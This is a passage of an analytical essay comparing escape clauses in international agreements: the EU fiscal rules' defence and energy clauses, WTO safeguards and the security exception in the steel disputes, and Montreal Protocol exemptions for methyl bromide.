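|---|---|---|
| Condition | Severe downturn in the euro area or the EU | Exceptional circumstances outside the state's control, with a major impact on its public finances |
| Safeguard | No danger to fiscal sustainability over the medium term | The same |
| Who starts it | The Commission, by a recommendation | The state, by a request that the Commission assesses |
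| Who decides | The Council | The Council, by qualified majority |
| Duration | One year | A time limit that the Council must specify |
| Extension | Up to a year at a time, while the downturn persists | Up to a year at a time, while the circumstances persist |

The reform gave the Board about half of what it had asked for. The law now specifies who decides. Between 2020 and 2023 the general clause continued until the Commission ended it, but now it lapses unless the Council renews it. However, the Commission still does the analysis itself, and the law still doesn't define a severe downturn numerically. A future Commission could repeat the argument of May 2022, although it would have to win a Council vote every year.

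The general clause had a first test in March 2026, when war in the Middle East had driven up energy prices. Sofokleous10's *Energy crisis* (2026) reported that the Commission advised the euro area's finance ministers against activating it. The Commission thought the risks had grown considerably but could not establish that a severe downturn had arrived or was imminent. Four years earlier, it had kept the clause active because of an energy shock and an uncertain outlook. Economic conditions were not identical in the two cases, but it also seems much easier to keep a clause active than to activate one.

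### Inviting everybody to use the national clause

In March 2025 the Commission invited all 27 members to use the national clause together, though the clause seems designed for a single country in difficulty, such as one recovering from an earthquake. The Commission argued in *Accommodating increased defence expenditure within the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025) that Russia's war against Ukraine and its threat to the rest of Europe were exceptional circumstances outside member states' control, and that they had a major impact on public finances by raising defence spending. The general clause was unavailable because there was no severe downturn, but by coordinating national requests the Commission could reach almost as many countries.

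The national escape clause for defence set its limits in advance. From 2025 to 2028, a state may exceed its spending path by as much as its defence spending has risen as a share of GDP since a reference year, up to 1.5% of GDP in any year. Pay and training count as well as weapons. The Commission proposed 2021 as the reference year so that states that rearmed soon after the invasion of Ukraine would not lose out to those that waited. Equipment contracted by the end of 2028 but delivered later still qualifies within the same cap. This is sensible because official statistics record military equipment on delivery.

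In July 2025 the Council activated the clause for 15 states: Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia. The Greek finance minister, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, called the decision a strategic victory that would give Greece another €500 million to spend in 2026. Flash.gr's *Ecofin* reported that Germany had to wait until its medium-term budget plan was ready. The Council activated the clause for Germany later in 2025, and for Austria and Spain in the first half of 2026.

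Italy held out longest of the states that eventually joined. In March 2025 its economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, welcomed the proposal but warned parliament that a rise in public debt would weaken heavily indebted countries and could threaten the stability of the euro area (iefimerida, *Ο εξοπλισμός της Ευρώπης να μην γίνει σε βάρος του κοινωνικού κράτους*). According to Defense News' *Italy lines up fallback plan for freeing €12 billion defense spending* (2025), the government did not want to use the clause while its deficit was above 3%, and preferred to try the EU's cheap defence loans first. Italy applied in September 2026, although still in an excessive deficit procedure, and on 9 November became the nineteenth state to get the clause.

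The Council has not applied the conditions very strictly. A state must show a major impact on its public finances, but the cases of Spain and Austria suggest that few defence programmes would fail this test. The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026) records that Spanish defence spending rose from 0.9% of GDP in 2024 to 1.0% in 2025. The ministers considered that rise together with Spain's commitment to meet NATO's capability targets and concluded that the impact was major. Austria's increase between 2021 and 2025 was 0.2 percentage points.

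### What goes in the accounts, and what falls due after 2028

The EU keeps a control account of each country's cumulative deviations from its spending path. In a country with debt above 60% of GDP, deviations of more than 0.3% of GDP in one year, or 0.6% in total, normally lead the Commission to start the deficit procedure. The Commission tracks spending covered by the national clause outside this account, as a memo item.

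Austria's defence spending, for example, was 0.6% of GDP in 2021, its reference year, and is planned to reach 1.0% in 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation Allowing Austria to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026). Austria may therefore exceed its path by 0.4% of GDP in 2026, well below the cap. If it overshot by 0.7%, the remaining 0.3% would go into the control account as usual. Austria is also in an excessive deficit procedure, and the Council will make the same allowance when it judges whether Austria has taken effective action. The Commission settles the exact amounts once the actual spending figures are in, so governments must regularly report their defence spending and plans.

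The clause does not change the definitions of deficit and debt. A euro borrowed for tanks still adds a euro to published debt, so lenders can see what the control account leaves out.

The Commission has estimated what would happen for each country if spending rose steadily to the full limit by 2028, compared with the path the Council originally set.

| Country | Defence spending, % of GDP | Extra deficit in 2028, points of GDP | Extra debt in 2028, points of GDP |
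|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.7 in 2024, 1.0 planned for 2026 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Spain | 0.9 in 2024, 1.0 in 2025 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Italy | 1.3 from 2024 to 2026, up to 0.9 points more by end-2028 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The Council expects that each of these countries will probably need an additional budget adjustment once the clause ends, to bring debt down and keep the deficit below 3% of GDP, but it gives no figure or timetable. As a rough guide to the scale, the new rules require countries whose deficits are too close to 3% to improve their underlying balance by 0.4% of GDP a year. At that rate, removing an extra deficit of 1.1% of GDP would take almost three years, on top of any cuts the country already had to make.

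This adjustment matters more than after an ordinary emergency because the extra spending is permanent. The Commission described the four years as a transition to a structurally higher level of defence spending, after which governments must find the money by shifting priorities within their budgets. The legal safeguard that the deviation must not endanger sustainability depends partly on a promise to do this. The ministers used the same wording for Austria and Spain, writing that the projected increases in deficit and debt are limited and that the country has committed itself to the necessary adjustment in its next plan. In 2003 the ministers also relied on promises from the countries concerned, but this time the law allows the deviation and limits it in case the promises fail.

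### Adding energy

In March 2026 the Commission ruled out the general clause, and also the national clause for energy costs. In the same paper it refused to class energy support as a one-off measure, because such support often becomes permanent even when introduced as temporary, and because governments have far more control over its size and design than they do when responding to a natural disaster. Both points apply about equally well to defence spending, for which the Commission had invited every member state to use the national clause a year earlier, though they were not its reasons for refusing that clause for energy.

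On 3 June, about ten weeks later, the Commission gave way in part to Italy's request for an exemption covering all emergency energy measures. Dombrovskis, by then the economy commissioner, announced that states could ask to extend their defence clause to energy, as Çakırtekin (2026) reported in *EU extends defense fiscal flexibility to energy investments*. The extension runs from 2026 to 2028 and is limited to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total. It covers measures that reduce dependence on fossil fuels but excludes subsidies for using them. Ta Nea's *Κομισιόν* (2026) listed heat pumps, solar panels and incentives to buy electric cars among the eligible items.

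The limits fall within the existing cap of 1.5%. In June Dombrovskis said that the few states which had already used the full 1.5% for defence could exceed it after a further check on the sustainability of their finances. But later Commission guidance kept the overall cap at 1.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *Middle East conflict prompts EU to expand budget rule flexibility for energy*. Only measures that a government funds itself and decided on after 28 February 2026 can qualify.

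Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* sets out the terms of the combined version approved for Italy. The country may exceed its path by the rise in its defence spending since 2024 plus the cost of eligible energy measures, up to 1.5% of GDP altogether. It must report to the Commission on the energy measures every April and October, and the Commission will decide which of them count. The government plans to spend an extra 0.3% of GDP on defence and 0.3% on energy in both 2027 and 2028, according to Teleborsa's *Ecofin, via libera alla clausola nazionale per l'Italia* (2026). That would use up the whole energy allowance but less than half of the overall cap. Giorgetti, who had been wary of extra debt twenty months earlier, called the energy extension an Italian battle that would benefit every European country wishing to use it.

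### Why so few countries asked

By mid-September 2026, more than three months after the announcement, only Italy and Greece had applied to use the escape clause for energy, whereas 18 states had used it for defence. The Commission approved Greece's request on 9 October (Pappous 2026, *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε ρήτρα διαφυγής για την ενέργεια αποκλειστικά για την Ελλάδα*).

For most countries the procedure was close to automatic, so the paperwork is unlikely to have put them off. In Euractiv's *Crise énergétique : les craintes du marché obligataire entravent les plans de l'UE*, analysts and officials blamed the bond markets instead. The war in Iran and worries about public finances had pushed government borrowing costs to their highest since the 2008 financial crisis. Mujtaba Rahman of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said governments were very worried that markets would punish them,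 especially if they did not all use the clause at the same time. Sander Tordoir, chief economist at the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, thought that outside Greece and Italy the bond market was a bigger concern than the EU's rules.

If they are right, lenders made an available escape clause unattractive, which ministers had rarely managed to do. Lenders charge more when they doubt that a borrower will repay, whether or not the Commission records the borrowing in a control account. A country that requests the clause on its own also draws attention to the state of its budget.

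The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because it consists of a few people's opinions about why governments did not apply for the clause. A Commission spokesperson gave another explanation, that some countries could fit their energy measures into their existing budgets and did not need the clause. That is plausible, given the limit of 0.3% of GDP a year. The two countries that did apply, Greece and Italy, also don't fit the theory well, since they have the highest debts in the EU relative to GDP and should have had the most to fear from lenders. Their governments may have wanted the flexibility more, or expected lenders to tolerate a small, capped amount. Some officials told Euractiv that the measure had still achieved its main purpose, which was to placate Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, who had criticised the Commission's response to the war.

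Rahman's remark about timing probably explains more than the general point about markets. In 2020 every government borrowed at once, so none of them stood out. The Commission said in March 2021 that the extra interest lenders demanded from riskier governments had stayed low, partly because of the EU's common response. The European Central Bank was also buying bonds heavily. The defence clause began with a joint invitation and 15 simultaneous approvals. The energy case had neither, and it came when borrowing was already expensive. Bond markets may therefore restrain a country that escapes on its own in a bad year for borrowers, but they did little to restrain 27 countries escaping together. Lenders also charge the higher rate whether the reason for escaping is good or bad, so a government facing a real emergency pays it too.

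### Scope creep or a working escape?

Critics can point to a clear pattern of loosening. The EU wrote the national clause for one country with an exceptional problem, and most of the EU now has it. The exceptional event was a war that had been going on for three years when the Commission invited countries to use the clause. Ministers accepted very small spending increases as a major impact, and the clause was extended to energy about ten weeks after the Commission had ruled that out. By 1 October 2026 the Greek and Italian prime ministers had written to ask for still more flexibility, according to Kostaki (2026), in *Κομισιόν*. Some northern governments were relieved that so few countries had taken up the energy offer. One diplomat told Euractiv there was a fear that too much flexibility would make other countries' debts less sustainable.

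Defenders can answer that the amounts have barely moved. The cap is still 1.5% of GDP, as it was in March 2025, and energy spending counts towards it. The Commission turned down Italy's broader request and kept fuel subsidies out. There is an end date, governments must report what they spend, and the Commission checks the figures before it excuses anything. None of this was true of the general clause between 2020 and 2023, when governments could depart from the requirements by as much as they liked until a date that the Commission moved.

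Each side is right about a different part of the clause. The grounds for using it have widened considerably and will probably widen further, because nearly any expensive international problem is outside a single country's control. The limit on the amount has held so far and is easier to defend, since a minister who wants more than 1.5% has to argue publicly for a different number. If drafters cannot define an emergency precisely, they may do better to limit what a state can do when it invokes one.

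The 2028 end date has not yet been tested. The Council can extend the clause by up to a year, more than once, if the circumstances persist, and Russia may well still be a threat in 2028. Pierrakakis, who now chairs the euro area's finance ministers, has said that governments must also gradually adapt their budgets, but the cuts will fall to the governments in office after 2028. An extension needs a qualified majority, currently 15 states with 65% of the EU's population. The 19 states that have the clause meet both thresholds, with more than 70% of the population. Any of them that wants more time in 2028 will find 18 others with the same interest, much as France and Germany could each count on the other's votes in 2003.

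## Trade safeguards and the price of an escape

The EU's escape clauses carry no charge of their own, though lenders may have made them expensive for some governments. World trade law has tried to make countries give something up when they use an escape clause. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) commits its members to limits on their tariffs. Its Article XIX lets a country temporarily raise a barrier again, called a safeguard, if a surge of imports is badly hurting one of its industries. In 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over the GATT's rules and added an Agreement on Safeguards, which sets out what a government must prove, how long it may keep the barrier and when its trading partners may retaliate.

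### From the complaint to the waiting period

A country can impose a safeguard only if imports have risen, either absolutely or relative to domestic production, because of unforeseen developments and the country's own trade commitments. The rise must also cause or threaten serious injury, which the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* defines as a significant overall impairment in the domestic industry's position. Officials look at sales, output, profits and jobs, among other things, but the agreement forbids them to attribute to imports any injury with another cause. If a steel industry is losing customers to domestic aluminium makers, for example, officials cannot attribute those losses to imports.

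The importing country carries out the investigation itself, but it must do so in public and promptly publish a detailed analysis of the case. *Article XIX*, an online summary of the texts, lists the public investigation as a requirement that the GATT of 1947 did not contain. The state that wants to escape therefore makes the first finding, and WTO judges can later check the written record.

If the industry passes the test, the government may raise a tariff or set a quota, but only as far as necessary to prevent or remedy the injury and help the industry adjust. A quota normally can't push imports below their average for the last three representative years. METI, the Japanese trade ministry, notes that the barrier must apply to a product from every source, so even when one exporter caused the problem, the barrier also affects the others, including the government's allies.

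A safeguard may last four years, or eight with an extension, and the government has to loosen it at regular intervals. Once it ends, the government must wait as long as the safeguard lasted, and at least two years, before imposing another on the same product. A lighter rule applies to very short safeguards.

The importing country is also supposed to compensate the exporters, for example by lowering its tariffs on other goods they sell. If the two sides can't agree within 30 days, the exporters may raise barriers of equivalent value. But since 1995 they have had to wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard complies with the agreement. The commentary *WTO Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of GATT* finds a tension between this delay and the WTO's dispute procedure. Exporters may retaliate early against an unlawful safeguard, but the judges usually take more than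 a year to rule.

### How much should an escape cost?

Rosendorff and Milner argue that the fee for using an escape clause should be neither trivial nor prohibitive. An invented example can illustrate the two limits. Suppose a trade agreement is worth 10 more per period to each of two countries than a trade war would be, and each country values a gain in the next period at 0.75 of the same gain now. The future periods are then worth 7.5, 5.6, 4.2 and so on, for a total of 30. In ordinary times, a government would gain 5 by raising its barriers for one period. Occasionally, an industry is in such trouble that the gain is 40. Breaking the agreement ends it permanently, so the government loses 30. If the government uses the escape clause instead, it pays a fee and the agreement continues.

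The table shows what a government would gain or lose, compared with simply complying, at three different fees.

| Fee | Ordinary times: escape | Ordinary times: break | Under pressure: escape | Under pressure: break | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −25 | 38 | 10 | Escapes every period |
| 15 | −10 | −25 | 25 | 10 | Complies in ordinary times, escapes under pressure |
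| 35 | −30 | −25 | 5 | 10 | Complies in ordinary times, breaks the agreement under pressure |

Any fee between 5 and 30 leads to the same behaviour as a fee of 15. Below 5, governments gain by escaping even when nothing is wrong, so both raise their barriers every period while the agreement formally remains in force. Above 30, using the clause is too expensive even in a crisis, so the agreement lasts only until the first one. A fee that is too high is hard to spot in advance, because in ordinary times governments comply without using the clause, just as they would with a fee of 15.

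Without an escape clause, the government would stay in the agreement through a crisis only if the future were worth at least 40 to it, which means valuing the next period at least 0.8 times as much as the current one. Less patient governments need a lower fee. If a government values the next period half as much as the current one, the future is worth 10 and the fee has to be between 5 and 10. If it values the next period a quarter as much, the future is worth about 3.3. That is less than the 5 it can gain by cheating in an ordinary period, so no fee will make it comply. Rosendorff and Milner claim that some fee can sustain cooperation however impatient the governments are, but they count a tolerated escape as cooperation.

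The ceiling of 30 is a simplification. When both countries can use the clause, the partner will escape in some future periods and the government will pay the fee itself in others, so the future is worth less than 30. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the ceiling therefore depends partly on the fee. The negotiators choose the fee that makes the agreement most valuable to them, or the ceiling if that is lower. The model's two countries are identical, so they want the same fee. Rosendorff and Milner expect that, in reality, a government easily captured by lobbies would want a lower fee than one that can resist them.

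A government that uses an escape clause pays the fee voluntarily because its partners would otherwise treat the escape as a breach and end the agreement. The international institution only has to check whether the government has paid and tell its partners.

### Did the price keep governments away?

Governments did favour less demanding escapes. According to Rosendorff and Milner, they invoked Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but have used the antidumping clause more than 2,000 times since 1970. Antidumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at less than fair value, and the importing country owes no compensation for them. American firms never averaged more than 11 safeguard filings a year, while their cases against dumping and foreign subsidies peaked at an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s.

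Some importing countries also pressed exporters to limit their own sales. An archived WTO page gives cars, steel and semiconductors as examples of these "voluntary" restraints. Exporters often accepted them because a smaller supply raised the price, and they kept the extra money that a tariff would have given to the importing government. The negotiations that created the WTO banned these restraints and introduced the three-year delay in retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner interpret this as an attempt to make safeguards more attractive relative to the alternatives, so that governments would use them instead.

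The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc objects that governments largely gave up compensation after the 1950s. If he is right, the penalty in the model was mostly absent for over three decades, yet governments did not invoke Article XIX every time an industry complained. Something else must have limited abuse, and Pelc's answer is that a government had to prove its need and let others judge the proof. In *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016), he argues that escape clauses exist to identify real necessity. The law can make a country report its hardship and its response, but can do little to control its behaviour while the hardship lasts.

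The figures don't settle the disagreement, because Article XIX was more demanding than antidumping duties in several ways. It carried a duty to compensate, set the highest standard of proof of injury, as Rosendorff and Milner note, and required a government to act against all exporters at once. Any of these could have put governments off.

Fees also favor rich countries, which can pay even when they have no emergency, while a poor country may be unable to pay during one. Requiring proof of an emergency treats countries more equally, but it depends on a judge whose decisions both sides accept.

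### The waiting period as a hidden fee

Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, explain why an escape clause would be useless if governments gave up nothing by using it. In their model, trade agreements set maximum tariffs, and only a government knows how much political pressure it faces. If the clause simply allows a higher maximum when pressure is high, every government will claim that its pressure is high, because it can still charge less than the higher maximum, and the normal maximum will have no effect.

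One remedy in Bagwell and Staiger's model is a payment to the exporting country. With the right scale of payments, patient governments would choose the tariffs that are best for the two countries together. Bagwell and Staiger are therefore wary of the WTO rule that allows three years of safeguards without compensation. They even see some merit in the banned export restraints, which in effect paid the exporters.

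They also offer an explanation for the waiting period. A government that uses the clause today cannot use it tomorrow, when it may need it more, so under mild pressure it will prefer to save it. They show that such a rule can make both countries better off, but only if the governments are patient, the emergency tariff is only slightly above the normal limit, and all levels of pressure within the possible range are about equally likely.

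A short waiting period may also fail to prevent routine use of the clause. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that there is no fee but a government that escapes in one period cannot do so in the next. Escaping in an ordinary period gains it 5. If a crisis comes in the next period, the government will have to break the agreement and gain 10 instead of the 40 it could have gained with the clause. That loss of 30 is worth 22.5 today, so on this rough calculation, saving the clause is worthwhile only if the chance of a crisis in the next period is above about 22%. If real emergencies are rarer than that, drafters would need a longer waiting period.

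Bagwell and Staiger suggest that the WTO may have meant its stronger courts to help determine whether a government's reasons for using an escape clause are genuine, but they leave open whether this is practical.

### American steel, 2002–2003

In June 2001 the United States Trade Representative asked the International Trade Commission, which investigates safeguard cases, to look into steel imports, according to Grossman and Sykes in *United States – Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*. The Commission found injury for many products. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% for three years. He exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan, which had free trade agreements with the United States.

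The EU requested consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute, on 7 March (antidumping.vn, *Dispute DS248*, 2015), two days after Bush announced the tariffs. Japan, South Korea, China, Switzerland, Norway, New Zealand and Brazil also complained. The eight complainants won before a panel in July 2003, and the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, upheld most of the result on 10 November.

The WTO's summary, *US – Steel Safeguards*, lists three main faults. First, the Commission had not adequately explained how unforeseen developments had led to the increase in imports of each product. Second, the United States had compared only the first and last import figures, a method the judges rejected, even though imports of several products, including flat-rolled carbon steel, were falling by the end of the period the Commission examined. Third, the Commission had counted imports from the four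 exempt countries when it assessed the injury, without showing that the other imports were enough to cause serious injury by themselves.

The judges found that the United States had not proved its case, which is the kind of check that Pelc thinks limits abuse. They did not find that American steelmakers were healthy, and many had gone bankrupt.

The EU had published a list of American goods worth about $2.2 billion a year and planned to put extra duties on them in mid-December, once the WTO had adopted the ruling. The list included citrus fruit and textiles from states that mattered in the 2004 presidential election. Bush ended the steel tariffs on 4 December, six days before the WTO adopted the ruling, and said they had achieved their purpose and economic circumstances had changed. *WTO Decision Striking Down U. S. Steel Safeguard Measures* (2004) cites a Washington Post report that his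 advisers thought the tariffs were eliminating more jobs in firms that used steel than they were saving in firms that made it.

The timing suggests that the threat of retaliation mattered a great deal, since firms that used steel had been complaining for more than a year and Bush did not act until days before the EU's deadline. But he had less to lose by then if his advisers had told him the tariffs were destroying jobs. The EU might have needed a much longer list to move a president who believed the tariffs were working.

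The United States claimed to be using an escape clause, but WTO judges found a breach, and it returned to compliance after more than 20 months of protection. It faced no penalty for those months because WTO remedies apply only to the future. The EU's planned retaliatory duties would have ended with the steel tariffs, and nobody had to compensate exporters for the sales they had already lost. A government that wants only a year or two of relief can therefore keep its tariffs while the case is heard and withdraw them without penalty if it loses.

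*When do international economic agreements allow countries to pay to breach?* (Pelc and Urpelainen 2015) distinguishes agreements in which compensation makes a violation acceptable from those in which only full compliance is acceptable. Article XIX was closer to the first type as long as governments actually provided compensation. The second type applies after a ruling against a safeguard, since retaliation is meant to last only until the country complies.

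### The exception a state judges for itself

By the end of 2003, WTO judges had ruled against every safeguard they had reviewed. The United States did not impose another general safeguard until January 2018, when it did so on washing machines and solar panels. Two months later it protected its steel industry again, this time without using Article XIX.

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The words "which it considers" seem to let each state judge its own case. The article does not require an injury test, a public investigation, compensation or a waiting period, and it sets no time limit.

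During the 1947 negotiations, an American delegate warned that the GATT security exception must not be so broad that countries could use security as a cover for commercial measures. Pinchis-Paulsen's *The Making of the GATT Security Exceptions* uses American archives to reconstruct what the United States meant by the wording. Governments then invoked the article fairly rarely, and not always convincingly. In 1975, for example, Sweden restricted shoe imports on the grounds that it needed a shoe industry for its emergency planning.

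In March 2018 President Donald Trump put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. James Mattis, his defence secretary, had written that the armed forces needed only about 3% of American output of each metal and that he was concerned about the effect on allies. The EU, China, Türkiye and others argued that the tariffs were really safeguards, and retaliated at once. The EU's duties covered American goods worth €2.8 billion. The United States replied that it was acting under Article XXI, and that only it could judge its security interests.

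In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that judges could check whether a war or an emergency in international relations existed. In December 2022, panels ruling on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye took a similar approach to the American steel and aluminium tariffs. In *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, the report on the Turkish complaint, the panel found that the tariffs had not been imposed during a war or such an emergency. The United States had pointed to a worldwide glut of steel, which the panels did not consider a grave enough emergency.

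The United States appealed in January 2023, when there were no judges to hear the case. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that the Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges for each case, and that it has heard no appeal since 2019 because the United States repeatedly blocked new appointments. An appeal stops a panel's ruling from taking effect, so the 2022 rulings have never become binding. The United States therefore benefited from a blocked outcome that it had caused.

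In 2023 two more panels ruled that the extra duties China and Türkiye had imposed in response to the American steel tariffs were unlawful. Countries whose exports are hit by a safeguard may retaliate quickly, but the panels held that the American tariffs were not safeguards, because the United States had imposed them on security grounds. By invoking Article XXI, the security exception, a government can therefore avoid the safeguard tests and deprive its partners of their fastest lawful response. Both rulings were also appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear them.

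Several countries retaliated despite the security exception, but not enough to change American policy for long. President Joe Biden replaced the tariffs with quotas for some allies, including the EU and Japan. In March 2025 Trump cancelled those arrangements and imposed a 25% tariff on steel and aluminium from every country, and in June he raised the rate to 50% for nearly all of them. The EU prepared countermeasures, then suspended them that August after reaching a trade deal with Washington. In 2026 there was still no court to hear the appeals against the 2022 rulings.

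The economist Jagdish Bhagwati called this pattern the "Law of Constant Protection", meaning that if governments close one route to protection, another opens. Pelc points out that Bhagwati found the idea empirically implausible, apparently because he was looking at trade as a whole, which became much freer in the second half of the twentieth century. For steel, however, the law holds up rather well. Even the EU, which had won the 2003 case, imposed a steel safeguard in 2018 to keep out steel that the American tariffs might divert to Europe. That safeguard reached the eight-year limit on 30 June 2026. In October 2025 the European Commission had proposed a replacement, with quotas almost 50% smaller and a 50% duty on imports above them. It planned to introduce the replacement by renegotiating the EU's tariff commitments under another article of the GATT, which has no waiting period.

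## Methyl bromide: one capped exemption and one uncapped

A government that cannot meet the WTO's safeguard tests can try the security exception, which has much looser requirements. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also has a strict exception and a lenient one. Both apply to methyl bromide, so they are easier to compare than the WTO's two.

Methyl bromide is a colourless, odourless and very poisonous gas. According to the United Nations' *Phasing out Methyl Bromide in developing countries*, farmers mainly used it to rid the soil of pests, diseases and weeds before planting crops such as strawberries, tomatoes and cut flowers. Mills and warehouses also fumigated grain and dried fruit with it. Some of the gas reaches the upper atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light.

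Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developed countries had to end production and consumption of methyl bromide by 1 January 2005, and developing countries ten years later. The trigger was a date, so nobody could dispute that it had fired. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so the deadline did not stop farmers from using gas made or imported earlier.

Two main exemptions allow new supplies. Under the critical-use exemption, the parties approve a stated tonnage for a stated use and year. The quarantine and pre-shipment exemption covers fumigation that keeps pests out of traded goods, and it has no limit. In an emergency, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country may also use up to 20 tonnes after notifying the Secretariat, which administers the Protocol, and the parties review the case afterwards.

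### The test for a critical use

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* sets out the test the parties agreed in 1997. The requesting government must determine that going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption". It must also determine that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop.

Even then, the parties should permit new production only if users have taken all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, existing stocks are insufficient, and there is a proper effort to develop alternatives and get them approved. Developed countries have to show that they have research programmes for this.

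The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises the parties, reviews all of these conditions except market disruption. The government seeking the exemption judges that condition itself. There is no fee of the kind in Rosendorff and Milner's model, but a country has to prove its need again for each new exemption. If the parties do not approve one, the ban applies in full.

### From the grower to the accounts

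In the United States, growers apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The government reviews their applications and nominates an amount, the parties authorise some or all of it, and the EPA then issues a rule allowing production. The EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* says that the process can take up to three years. Growers who wanted the gas for 2015 had to apply by 29 August 2012.

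Canada's request for 2025 shows the later steps. Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes to fumigate the soil of a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), the Panel's methyl bromide committee put questions to Canada before meeting in March 2024. Canada argued that the island's groundwater protections ruled out the main alternative fumigants, and that growing the plants without soil was expensive and hard to scale up.

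The committee compares each request with the last amount approved, and the parties have told countries to avoid increases. It can recommend less than a country wants, or say it cannot assess the request until it gets more information. Canada's request was 26% below its 2024 exemption, and the committee recommended the full amount.

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties approved it later that year in a decision urging all countries to "strive to respect" the committee's findings. Canada also had to account for what it had acquired, used and kept in stock, and the Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) records that Canada has submitted its report for 2025. This may have been the last round, since Canada planned to stop requesting exemptions by 2026 and the Secretariat's list of them ends with 2025.

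### The American requests and the stockpile

The first rounds were much harder. In November 2003 the parties met in Nairobi to settle the exemptions for 2005. Developed countries had to cut production by 70% that year, and the United States had done so, CBS News reported. It now wanted an exemption equal to 39% of its 1991 level for 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The exemption would therefore have been larger than the amount allowed before the total ban. The Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, objected that this would raise use instead of lowering it.

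The Nairobi meeting broke down. According to a summary on European Sources Online, the European Commission blamed demands for far-reaching exemptions, mainly from the United States but also from some EU members. The parties met again in Montreal in March 2004 and agreed to what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) calls a double cap, with separate limits on use and production. Leahy (2004), in *A Step Backwards for the Ozone Layer*, reported that American use could reach 35% of the 1991 level, but anything above 30% had to come from existing stocks. A further decision that November raised the American total to 37%.

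The United States produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, the first year of the ban. Scaled from the EPA's percentages, that is just under 30% of the 1991 level, about the same as the limit for the previous two years. The ban therefore hardly reduced the new supply available to American growers that year.

The stockpile made this harder to justify. The parties were supposed to permit production only if stocks could not meet the need, but American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the American exemption of 9,553 tonnes for 2005. The official accounts for 2005 counted only gas acquired for critical uses, so they showed 443 tonnes left at the end of the year. The EPA's website put company inventories at 9,974 tonnes.

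The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel accepts that stocks are private property, that their owners might not release them for critical uses, and that any trade needs some reserve. The EPA's *Other Regulatory Information* called the inventory a safety net. But a reserve larger than a full year's exemption is well above what normal trade needs. The parties enforced the condition on stocks weakly in the early years, and to that extent the exemption was a loophole.

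### The two tonnages

The table shows the critical-use tonnages that the parties approved and the quarantine and pre-shipment tonnages that countries reported. Figures above 1,000 are rounded to the nearest hundred. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) says that quarantine and pre-shipment use had stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than 20 years, and the table uses that estimate for years before 2010.

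| Year | Critical uses, developed countries | US share of these | Critical uses, developing countries | Quarantine and pre-shipment, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,100 | 60% | Ban not yet in force | About 10,000 |
| 2006 | 13,400 | 60% | Ban not yet in force | About 10,000 |
| 2008 | 7,000 | 77% | Ban not yet in force | About 10,000 |
| 2010 | 3,900 | 84% | Ban not yet in force | 11,000 |
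| 2012 | 1,300 | 79% | Ban not yet in force | 8,900 |
| 2014 | 484 | 91% | Ban not yet in force | 11,100 |
| 2016 | 270 | 87% | 388 | 8,400 |
| 2018 | 35 | 0 | 210 | 10,700 |
| 2020 | 34 | 0 | 55 | 9,500 |
| 2022 | 34 | 0 | 10 | 7,900 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Reports incomplete |

Approved amounts overstate what farmers used. In 2005 the countries that filed accounts used about 11,500 tonnes, although the parties had approved 16,000 for them. But some growers were also using up old stocks, so the committee warns that a fall in exemptions does not always mean a switch to alternatives. It thinks that about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks may remain.

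Most of the fall came from smaller requests, not from refusals by the committee and the parties. Developed countries requested 18,700 tonnes for 2005 and 412 for 2015. From 2005 to 2013 the parties approved between 80% and 96% of the tonnage requested each year. Governments may have asked for less because they expected a refusal, but the approval rates can't show how often that happened.

### The exemption without a limit

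Under Article 2H of the Protocol, methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment doesn't count toward a country's production or consumption. A country that fumigates export timber therefore isn't escaping an obligation, because the obligation never covered that use. No committee checks whether the exporter could have used something else, and the parties set no tonnage limit. Countries only have to report the amounts, a duty the parties agreed in Beijing in 1999.

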